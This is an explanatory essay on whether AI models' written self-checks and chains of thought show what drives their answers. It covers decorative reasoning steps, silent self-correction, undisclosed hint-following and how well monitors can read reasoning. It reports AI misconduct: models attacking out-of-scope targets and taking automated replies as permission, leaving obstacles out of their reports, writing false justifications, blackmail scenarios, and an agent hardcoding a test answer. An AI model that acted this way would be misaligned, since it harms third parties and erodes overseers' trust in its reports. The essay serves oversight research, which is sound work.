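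The instructions were part of the problem. When AISI stated that anything not listed was out of scope, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, Financial Express reports. But unclear instructions can't explain how Astra handled permission. It often asked before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

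Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. OpenAI says that in its own alignment evaluations, Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Even so, Astra's actions were inconsistent with what its reasoning had acknowledged.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a model from Anthropic. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated replications, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave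 similar results.

The Mythos 5 result supports putting the check in a separate call. When asked, the model could correctly say that the attack would harm people, and a program that asked before each risky step could have used that answer to block the attack. Without that question, the overseer would have had to find the problem in reasoning where the model argued the opposite.

A model can also fail to report what it has noticed. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work.

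### Corrections that the counts miss

The strongest reply to Kang and colleagues is that their method misses any correction made before the first candidate answer. If the model multiplying 17 by 24 writes "17 × 4 is 58, no, 68" and then gives 408 as its first candidate, that candidate is right and the method records no correction. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before its first candidate and 3,558 after it, so the method could not detect corrections in more than three-quarters of its reasoning.

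This also allows another reading of the fine-tuning result, that reflective training texts may improve first answers by teaching a model to check its intermediate steps sooner. The models trained on more reflection used about as many tokens to reach their first answer as the others did, which is weak evidence against this reading because more checking would normally take more text. But the study doesn't rule out that they checked more efficiently.

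The counts also come almost entirely from mathematics, where the model can consult only its own reasoning. A coding agent gets outside evidence when it runs its program and sees a test fail. Even in Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment, the models improved much more when they could adapt known trick questions (from 29% to 60%) than when they had to invent new ones (from 17% to 28%). The eight models in *First Try Matters* date from 2025 or earlier. AISI's tests of newer models measure whether the models respect limits, so those tests can't show whether the rate of correction has since risen.

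The second premise is only partly right. Reasoning models do write checks, and some work, but they usually fail to correct a wrong answer the model has already stated. This may be due more to how developers trained the models than to reflection itself. DeepSeek's reward for right answers, for example, reinforced every "wait" in a successful attempt, useful or not.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained a model to check its own solutions to mathematics problems. They showed it solutions it had written, half of them right and half wrong, asked for a verdict on each, and based the reward only on whether the verdict was correct. Kang and colleagues had instead trained their models to imitate texts that happened to contain corrections.

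After training only to judge solutions, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly judged 62.3% of another model's solutions, up from 45.6%. Training the same model to solve problems left its judgement almost unchanged, at 46.0%. The models trained only to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, using much less text. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to judge scored 38.4% and the model trained to solve scored 38.9%, but the first used about a quarter as many tokens.

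To test whether the skill carried over into reasoning, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked each model to continue. The models trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the original models or those trained to solve problems. This is closer to real correction than anything in the fine-tuning experiments, because the errors were known to be present and came before any final answer. But a model could also have succeeded by ignoring the faulty steps and starting over, without finding the mistake.

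These results cover only small models and mathematics. Training to judge had the smallest advantage in the largest model Chen and colleagues tested, which has 7 billion parameters. That model gave correct verdicts 69.5% of the time after training to judge and 68.8% after ordinary training to solve problems.

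## Written checks without effect and effective checks without words

Counting how often reflection changes a written answer doesn't show whether a check that left the answer unchanged influenced the model, or whether the model fixed a mistake without writing about it. Researchers have studied both questions in much the same way, by putting wrong numbers into a model's reasoning and seeing what happens to its answer.

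### Scoring a single step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, devised a score for how much each step of a chain of thought affects the answer, counting every sentence as a step. They cut the reasoning off right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning. Then they alter the step and measure the probability again. They shift the step's numbers by up to 3 in either direction, so "17 × 4 is 68" might become "18 × 2 is 71", or delete the step if it has no numbers.

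That comparison alone could mislead. If the earlier steps already settle the answer, altering a check that repeats them changes little, even if the check could have established the answer by itself. Zhao and colleagues therefore make the same comparison again after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps. Writing P for the probability of the model's original answer, they calculate:

necessity = P(earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(earlier steps intact, step altered)

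sufficiency = P(earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(earlier steps altered, step altered)

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is half the sum of their absolute values:

TTS = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The team counts a step as decorative, meaning it has almost no causal effect on the answer, if its score is 0.005 or less.

Suppose a model has multiplied 17 by 24 correctly and then writes "Let me verify: 17 × 4 is 68." Altering this sentence lowers the probability of 408 from 0.990 to 0.986 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.312 to 0.310 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.003, so the check is decorative: it barely changes the answer's probability. In another run, altering the same sentence lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.70 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is now 0.425, and the answer clearly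 depends on the check.

Because the formula uses absolute values, a high score shows only that a step had influence. A check that introduces an error can score as high as one that corrects an error.

### How much of the reasoning is decorative

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score of the eight models compared. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps.

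Many of the remaining steps had little effect either. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs worked on AIME problems, its steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Influential sentences alternated with sentences that had little effect within the same chain of thought. Later steps tended to score higher, but an overseer could not find the influential ones just by reading the end.

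Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model had calculated the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked the value out to more decimal places, again getting about 4.14. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. In another example, Nemotron3-Nano checked its simplification of a trigonometric expression, and altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion.

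Both answers were already right, so the checks had nothing to correct. Zhao and colleagues also altered the numbers in the earlier steps and left a correct check in place, so that the check could make a difference. In one example, the model followed the check and gave the right answer, but in another it ignored the check and gave a wrong one. An overseer reading the second example would see the right calculation followed by an answer that contradicts it.

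Zhao and colleagues could sometimes make a model use a check it had ignored by steering it, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations as it runs. They got these numbers by subtracting the average activations at steps that scored zero from the average at steps that scored 0.9 or more. They then steered models in cases where the model had written a correct check, ignored it and answered wrongly. Steering at the check's tokens in the most responsive layer led to the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The check's wording was the same with and without steering, so an overseer could not have told from it whether the model would use the check. The 51% doesn't show how common ignored checks are, because the researchers selected cases where the model had failed.

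A related test suggests that the steering affects the model's use of a step and doesn't simply improve answers. When the team applied it to altered steps that a distilled Qwen model had been ignoring on MATH, the model's right answers became wrong in 49.8% of cases, compared with 2.0% when the team steered with a random list of numbers. The effect was much smaller in a Llama model, at 14.0% compared with 5.0%.

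Zhao and colleagues also used the score to shorten reasoning. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They then trained Nemotron3-Nano on 300 of its own chains of thought, after removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from each. On new MATH problems, its average reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488, while accuracy stayed at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper reports 66%, which is close to the share of tokens that remained.

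### Why a low score may not mean an idle step

A redundant step can still be useful. If a model calculates 408 by a second route and gets the same result, the second calculation changes nothing, but it might have mattered if the results had differed. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measured how common redundant steps are by cutting steps from the end of correct chains of thought and making the model answer immediately. Across four reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems, an average of more than 60% of the steps could be removed without losing the right answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median response needed only its first step.

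The sufficiency term deals with some of this redundancy, because it tests a step after the earlier ones have become unreliable. It can't help when the model could have answered from the question alone, because the probability of the right answer then stays high whatever happens to the reasoning, and even a sound check scores close to zero.

The True-Thinking Score also misses any effect a step has through the text that follows it, because Zhao and colleagues make the model answer right after the step. "Maybe I should split the shape differently" does little for an immediate answer but may lead to the calculation that solves the problem. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of influence by having models rewrite everything from a chosen sentence onwards, 100 times per sentence. Models often restated an idea after the researchers had removed it. When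 the researchers made sure the idea didn't return, sentences that set out a plan affected the outcome more than other kinds in a scenario where models could blackmail someone. The difference didn't appear without this control.

Artificial edits can also make a step look less important than it is. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other sources had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating blackmail. Models seem to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit what they were already writing.

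This creates a problem for any score that tests a step by putting wrong numbers in it. A model may read "18 × 2 is 71", detect the error and silently use the right numbers. Its answer then stays the same, so the score counts the step as decorative even though the model has just checked it. Silent repair can't explain the cases where a model had a correct check available and still answered wrongly, so those cases are better evidence of models ignoring checks than the overall share of low-scoring steps is.

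Written doubt is also somewhat connected to a model's internal confidence. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from its activations. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. In those responses, 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a decision to backtrack, compared with 4.5% in the others. They write that such steps occur "almost exclusively" when the model's internal confidence shifts, but these figures show only that the steps are about half as common when it doesn't.

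In one example from Boppana and colleagues, R1 at first favoured the Python 2 answer to a question about Python 3. At step 38 it wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to the right answer. Across all responses, though, they found no consistent relationship between when a model wrote about reconsidering and when its internal confidence shifted. An overseer can therefore treat "wait" as a modest sign that the model was unsure during the response, but not as evidence of when it changed its answer.

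### Right answers after wrong reasoning

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for corrections that models make without writing about them. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models trained to reason on R1's outputs, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of a chain of thought, stopping right after a deliberate arithmetic error, and the tested model continued it as its own reasoning.

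In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model continued from there, calculated that ten eggs were left and ended its reasoning with $20. Its answer then used 3 + 4 = 7, which left nine eggs and gave $18, without mentioning the change.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. On GSM8K, the R1 models reached the right answer this way in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error in their written reasoning in fewer than 6%. On the harder MATH500 problems, they self-corrected silently in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in writing much more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. It corrected the error silently in 20.1% of the GSM8K cases. For MATH500, the paper gives this rate as 10.8% in one place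 and 5.8% in another.

Only the act of correction is hidden, since anyone who has both texts can see that $20 became $18.

### Memory, starting over, or noticing the error

GSM8K is public, so the models might have remembered the answers from training. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names, settings and numbers. They also tested whether the models ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again from the question. In one version, they hid the question when the model wrote its answer. In another, they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". In a third, they added "Wait" to the reasoning to encourage the model to reconsider.

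The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems, or rewritten versions of them, in which the reasoning stayed wrong but the final answer was right.

| Model | Original test | New problems | Question hidden | "Based on my thinking above" | "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| R1, 8 billion | 55.1 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 21.8 |
| R1, 14 billion | 77.4 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 31.5 |
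| R1, 32 billion | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

Memory of published answers can't explain the results on new problems. The evidence that the models noticed the error is weaker, because the faulty reasoning still contains most of the facts even when the question is hidden. In the egg example, it still says that Janet eats three eggs and uses four for muffins, so a model could add these numbers again without noticing that the earlier total was wrong.

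When the team ended the reasoning immediately after the error, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model rose from 55.1% to 67.3%. This also fits the explanation that models rework the problem when they write the answer, and that a longer stretch of faulty reasoning makes them more likely to go wrong. Hidden self-correction does happen in the sense that the model still reaches the correct answer, but the controls don't establish that it detected the error first.

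The last column matters most for oversight. On GSM8K, adding "Wait" more than halved the rate of silent correction in every model. Phan and colleagues attribute this to models correcting the error in their reasoning instead, so this one-word prompt may turn some silent corrections into written ones. On MATH500, however, silent correction became slightly more common.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the activations that accompanied recovery. They took 1,000 GSM8K training problems and compared two runs of each. In the normal run, the reasoning and the answer were both right. In the other, they had inserted an error and the reasoning stayed wrong, but the answer was right. They averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each answer. Writing these averages as h and the number of problems as N, the critique vector is:

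v = (1/N) × Σ (h with inserted error − h in normal run)

Adding αv to the models' activations, where v is the steering vector, strengthens the pattern when α = 1 and weakens it when α = −1. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, strengthening it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The words that the vector most strongly promotes include "Wait" in the 32-billion-parameter R1 model and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B.

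Adding the vector also helped models find errors in solutions they were given. One solution had 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model normally wrote that this looked correct, but with the vector added it found that the sum was 29. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, strengthening the vector improved error detection by about 5 percentage points. Overall accuracy, which also depends on accepting correct solutions, rose by only 1.8 to 2.5 points. In some cases steering made Qwen3-4B worse at recognising correct solutions.

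It is less clear what the vector represents. The two sets of runs differ both in whether the model recovered from an error and in whether there was faulty reasoning to recover from. Phan and colleagues tested this with a classifier they had trained to tell the two sets apart. They applied it to runs with an inserted error from which the model had not recovered, and it labelled 64% to 68% of them as recovered. They consider this close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a classifier that detected recovery should have rejected nearly all of these runs, so this one probably responds partly to the faulty reasoning itself.

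A second classifier, which compared only runs with inserted errors, did distinguish recovered from unrecovered runs well. Its success could still come from differences in the text, because a recovered answer contradicts the reasoning before it, while an unrecovered one usually agrees with it. The steering results are better evidence that the vector influences error correction, whatever else it represents.

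### Inserted errors and the models' own

Hidden self-correction was rare when Phan and colleagues inserted no errors. Across all these runs, the reasoning was wrong but the answer right in 1.9% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K, and in 0.5% or less for every other combination of model and problem set. These percentages are low partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. Among runs with wrong reasoning, the share that still reached the right answer ranged from zero to about 11%, far below the 55% to 78% for inserted errors on GSM8K.

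The gap probably comes from the kind of mistake. A model that can add 3 and 4 will usually get 7 when it repeats the sum. If it has misunderstood the question or doesn't know the right method, it will probably make the same mistake again. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives this distinction some support. Training on artificial errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when the researchers tried to include every plausible kind of mistake.

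Recovery from inserted errors also isn't unique to reasoning models. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found it in ordinary models such as Llama 3.3 70B. These models sometimes wrote that they might have made a mistake and sometimes continued with the right value without mentioning an error. Every model in that study except R1 still did noticeably worse after an inserted error.

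A model's activations may contain signs of an error that the model neither mentions nor corrects. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to predict from activations whether a model's reasoning would lead to a wrong answer. For a small Qwen model, the probe scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After only the first step of reasoning, it scored 0.79, while a simple classifier that read the text of that step scored 0.59. When asked to rate its confidence out of 5, the model averaged 4.55 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for right reasoning.

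Yuan and colleagues could not use this signal to correct the errors. Steering two Qwen models away from the pattern raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Even asking for a second attempt only on answers that were actually wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point. The probe may also have detected difficult problems more than individual mistakes. When used to choose among 12 attempts at the same problem, it did worse than a majority vote. For the one reasoning model in the study, it did not reliably separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem, although only 14 problems were suitable for that test.

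The critique vector had a similarly limited effect on ordinary problems. Adding it raised the 32-billion-parameter R1 model's score on the 2024 AIME from 63.3% to 66.7%, or one extra problem out of 30. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K fell from 71.3% to 70.3%. Steering seems to help most when the model can already fix the mistake.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found the same weakness in four families of open models. Inserted expressions of doubt steered the models away from wrong paths, but the models mostly failed to notice errors on their own. Even when shown where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

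### What an overseer can infer

An overseer can test the claim in a written check as they would test one in a separate critique, so even a check that had no effect on the answer can help them judge it. But a written check doesn't show that the answer depended on it, or that the model would have changed its answer if the check had failed.

The final answer sometimes provides more evidence of whether a check had an effect. If a check finds an error and the answer uses the corrected value, the correction probably had an effect, although the model could have reached the same value in another way. If the answer keeps the value the check rejected, the overseer knows the model didn't act on its finding and should examine the answer before using it.

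The absence of a written check doesn't show whether the model checked its work silently or not at all. When the models in Phan and colleagues' ordinary runs ended their reasoning with a wrong answer, the final answer was also wrong in at least 89% of cases. An overseer who finds an uncorrected mistake in a model's reasoning should therefore expect the answer to be wrong, at least on mathematics problems like these. If the answer differs from the conclusion of the reasoning, a program can flag the mismatch for a person to investigate, but this won't detect a correction the model makes before it writes the wrong number.

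To find out whether a check mattered, someone has to change or remove it and run the model again, preferably many times. This is fairly easy with a critique scaffold, because the tester can withhold the critique from the reviser and compare the results, as Madaan and colleagues did when they removed the feedback in Self-Refine. With a reasoning model, the tester must edit the chain of thought and have the model continue from the edited version. Outside overseers can do this with open models such as R1, but not when a developer hides the raw reasoning and accepts no edits to it.

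## Whether written reasoning names what drove the answer

A check can change a model's answer and still leave out the main reason for it. Suppose a model must choose between 398 and 408 as the product of 17 and 24, and a note with the question says a professor believes it is 398. The model writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, correctly adds them, rechecks the addition, and chooses 398. If it would have written 68 without the note, the professor's opinion decided the answer, but the reasoning never mentions it.

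Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning can be faithful and still wrong. If the question contains no note and the model reaches 398 because it miscalculates 17 × 4, its reasoning shows the error that produced the answer. Plausible reasoning can be unfaithful, because plausibility depends only on how convincing a reader finds it. A step that affects the answer, and so isn't decorative, may still leave out part of what produced the answer. In the professor example, the false product 58 may well lead the model to 398, but the reader doesn't learn why the model wrote 58.

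In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide faithfulness into four requirements. Causal relevance means that changing a step should change the conclusion, and causal dependence means that the conclusion should come from the stated reasoning. Completeness means that the reasoning should disclose every critical cause, though not every computation. Soundness means that the reasoning should follow proper standards such as logic, but they apply this requirement less strictly because a model may really have reasoned badly. The example with the professor fails on completeness, which rechecking the addition would not fix.

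### Hints that models followed and didn't mention

Researchers were testing for such omissions before reasoning models existed. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right option always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their written explanations, and instead argued in detail for whatever they had picked.

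Anthropic repeated the idea with two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who reused the design, lists its six types of hint:

- someone's opinion about the answer
- a claim that the model had given this answer before
- a visual pattern that marks one option
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- information about which answer the automatic grader expects
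- an answer that the prompt describes as coming from unauthorised access

The researchers asked each question with and without the hint. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they counted the hint as used and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. They could therefore tell what had influenced the model without relying on its written reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. An overseer who takes long reasoning as a sign of care would therefore tend to trust the chains that left the hint out.

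In a further experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of disclosing that they had followed the hints. Young puts the disclosure rate below 2%. This is the most worrying result for self-critique, because training that scores only the final answer reinforces a successful shortcut whether or not the model discloses it. When Anthropic's researchers used ordinary training on right answers, disclosure improved modestly and then levelled off.

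### A method the model didn't use

A model can also misdescribe its own method when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) follows the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

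Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own method for doing it. The model gave its explanation after answering, so the example is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A reader can use the explanation to confirm that 36 + 59 is 95, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict which sums the model gets wrong.

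The same research includes a case closer to the hint experiments. Anthropic asked the model for a result that depended on the cosine of a large number, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which the cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a value that fitted. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the activations matched the steps the model wrote. This kind of tracing can show that a particular explanation is false, but it captures only a fraction of a model's computation. In 2025 it took people several hours to trace a prompt of a few dozen words, which was far too slow for checking long chains of thought.

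### Disclosure rates in newer models

In February and March 2026, Young ran the hint test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was barely related to model size, but newer models had higher rates than older ones from the same developer. The rate for DeepSeek's older R1, for example, was 74.8%.

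R1 was in both studies and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, so the higher rates in Young's study are not evidence of progress since 2025. Young gives three reasons for the rise: the new hints were more explicit, the available version of R1 may have changed, and the judge that decided what counted as an acknowledgement was probably more lenient. Using only wrong hints may also have raised the rate. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

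The measured rate of disclosure can depend heavily on the judge. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a vote by three language models on the cases the search missed. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the percentage of cases that each method counted as disclosure.

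| Model | Phrase search | Search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the second method and seventh by the third. The results differed most for the professor's opinion, where the second method found disclosure in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often went on to argue as if they had reached the answer independently. Even a bare mention helps an overseer know where to look. Young concludes that rates from studies with different judges can't be meaningfully compared, which also applies to the 25% and 39%.

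Comparable figures for closed models are harder to get. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model used the hints much less often than earlier models, which made the test less informative because it only covers answers that a hint has changed. Where a developer shows only a summary of the reasoning, the summary may also leave out a mention of the hint that was in the full reasoning.

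Models acknowledge the influence of hints far more often in their reasoning than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An overseer without access to the raw reasoning would miss most of these acknowledgements. Whether reasoning is faithful is a separate question from whether it is useful to a monitor, since reasoning that leaves out the decisive influence may still contain enough to alert one.

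### Does leaving out the hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test fails to distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. Their title is a reply to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They point out that a model's computation is spread over a vast number of activations, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. A hint may influence the steps a model writes without being mentioned in them.

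They applied two other tests to chains that had failed the mention test. In the 17 × 24 example, the reasoning fails the mention test because the model switched to 398 without mentioning the professor.

The Filler Tokens test replaces the entire chain of thought with three dots and leaves the question and the professor's note unchanged. If the model now answers 408, the reasoning contributed to its original answer of 398, and the test counts the reasoning as faithful. If the model still answers 398, the note was enough to produce that answer without the reasoning, and the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

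The other test, Faithfulness through Unlearning Reasoning Steps (FUR), alters the model rather than the text. It applies only if the model also answers 398 without writing any reasoning. The researchers then train the model to unlearn one step, such as "17 × 4 is 58", and ask the question again, still without written reasoning. If the answer changes, the model had relied on what that step states. One such step is enough for FUR to count the whole chain as faithful. The two tests mostly cover different cases, since Filler Tokens requires the answer to change when the reasoning is removed and FUR requires it to stay the same.

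In every setting, at least 80% of the chains from three small models failed the mention test. More than 20% of the failed chains counted as faithful under Filler Tokens in many settings, and 60% did in one. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the failed chains that FUR could evaluate counted as faithful under that test, on every task and with every type of hint. The results depended heavily on the model, with Google's gemma-3-4b doing better on Filler Tokens and worse on FUR.

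Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. With P for the probability of the hinted answer, they calculate two effects:

direct effect = P(hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, hinted reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

The original reasoning is what the model writes without the hint (here, the note), and the hinted reasoning is what it writes with it. Suppose the probability of 398 is 0.02 with the original reasoning and no note. Adding the note but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.10, a direct effect of 0.08. Leaving out the note but substituting the hinted reasoning, which contains the false product, raises it from 0.02 to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.58. In this case, most of the note's effect comes through the written reasoning.

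For hints from a professor, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero in all three small models, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. When the answer was in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the models took the answer from the metadata and wrote the reasoning to fit. But for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the reasoning it wrote with an answer key in view made the hinted answer less likely once the key was removed.

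Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For gemma-3-4b with the professor's opinion as the hint, the chance was close to 90% at k = 16. They take this as a sign that the model had merely left the hint out of most versions. But a model that mentions a hint in 13% of its runs would reach 89% in 16 tries, and an overseer normally has only one chain to read. With the other two types of hint, extra samples made little difference to the small models.

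The language model used to check whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the Filler Tokens and FUR tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and got the same overall result, so these errors probably don't account for their main finding.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava claim that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that the mention test can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. In terms of their four requirements, Filler Tokens and FUR test whether the reasoning, or what it states, matters to the answer. Neither tests completeness, and an overseer who wants to know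 about the professor needs the reasoning to be complete.

How much it matters to an overseer that the reasoning omits an influence depends on the task. If a hint works by introducing a false step, such as a wrong value for 17 × 4, anyone who checks the multiplication will catch the error without knowing about the hint. Suppose instead that a model is comparing two job applicants, and a bias against one of them leads it to list her weaknesses and the other's strengths. Every statement may be true, so the model can recheck each one without finding an error. Catching the bias would require checking how the model chose what to list, and nothing in the text indicates a need for that.

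### Whether a separate critic would notice

A separate critique can just as easily leave out what drove it, so these findings alone don't show that reflection inside the reasoning is worse. A program could withhold the professor's note from a separate critic, but only if someone had already recognised the note as a problem.

A little evidence suggests that models can recognise, in a separate session, faults they passed over while reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes answers to difficult questions in which models took plainly illogical steps without disclosing them. People confirmed 13 such answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and when the model graded its own work in a new session, it flagged a step in all 13. DeepSeek-R1 did so in both of its cases, but an older Qwen model did so in only 3 of 10. Claude also wrongly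 flagged 40 of its 69 answers, and R1 34 of its 172, so a person would have had to sort through far more false reports than real ones.

An overseer who suspects a particular influence can test for it more directly by running the question again without it, as the researchers did. If the answer changes repeatedly when the professor's note is removed, the note matters, regardless of the written reasoning. This test requires control over the prompt but no access to the chain of thought, so it also works on models whose developers hide the reasoning.

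## Whether a reader can catch misconduct in the reasoning

An overseer can catch misconduct without knowing everything that led a model to its answer. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a multiplication function so that it passes some tests, one of which multiplies 17 by 24. The agent can't find the bug. It writes in its chain of thought, "I'm short of time, so I'll return 408 whenever the inputs are 17 and 24", and then does so. Suppose it actually got the idea from an old file in which a programmer had used the same trick, and time had nothing to do with it. The reasoning is unfaithful because it leaves out the real influence and gives a false motive, but anyone who reads it can still tell that the agent is about to cheat.

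Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect given properties of a model's behaviour, here mainly from its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes that it intends to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. Monitorability also depends on the property being looked for. A monitor (a model that reads another model's reasoning or actions for signs of misconduct) could easily catch the cheating model but might learn nothing from a biased comparison of job applicants.

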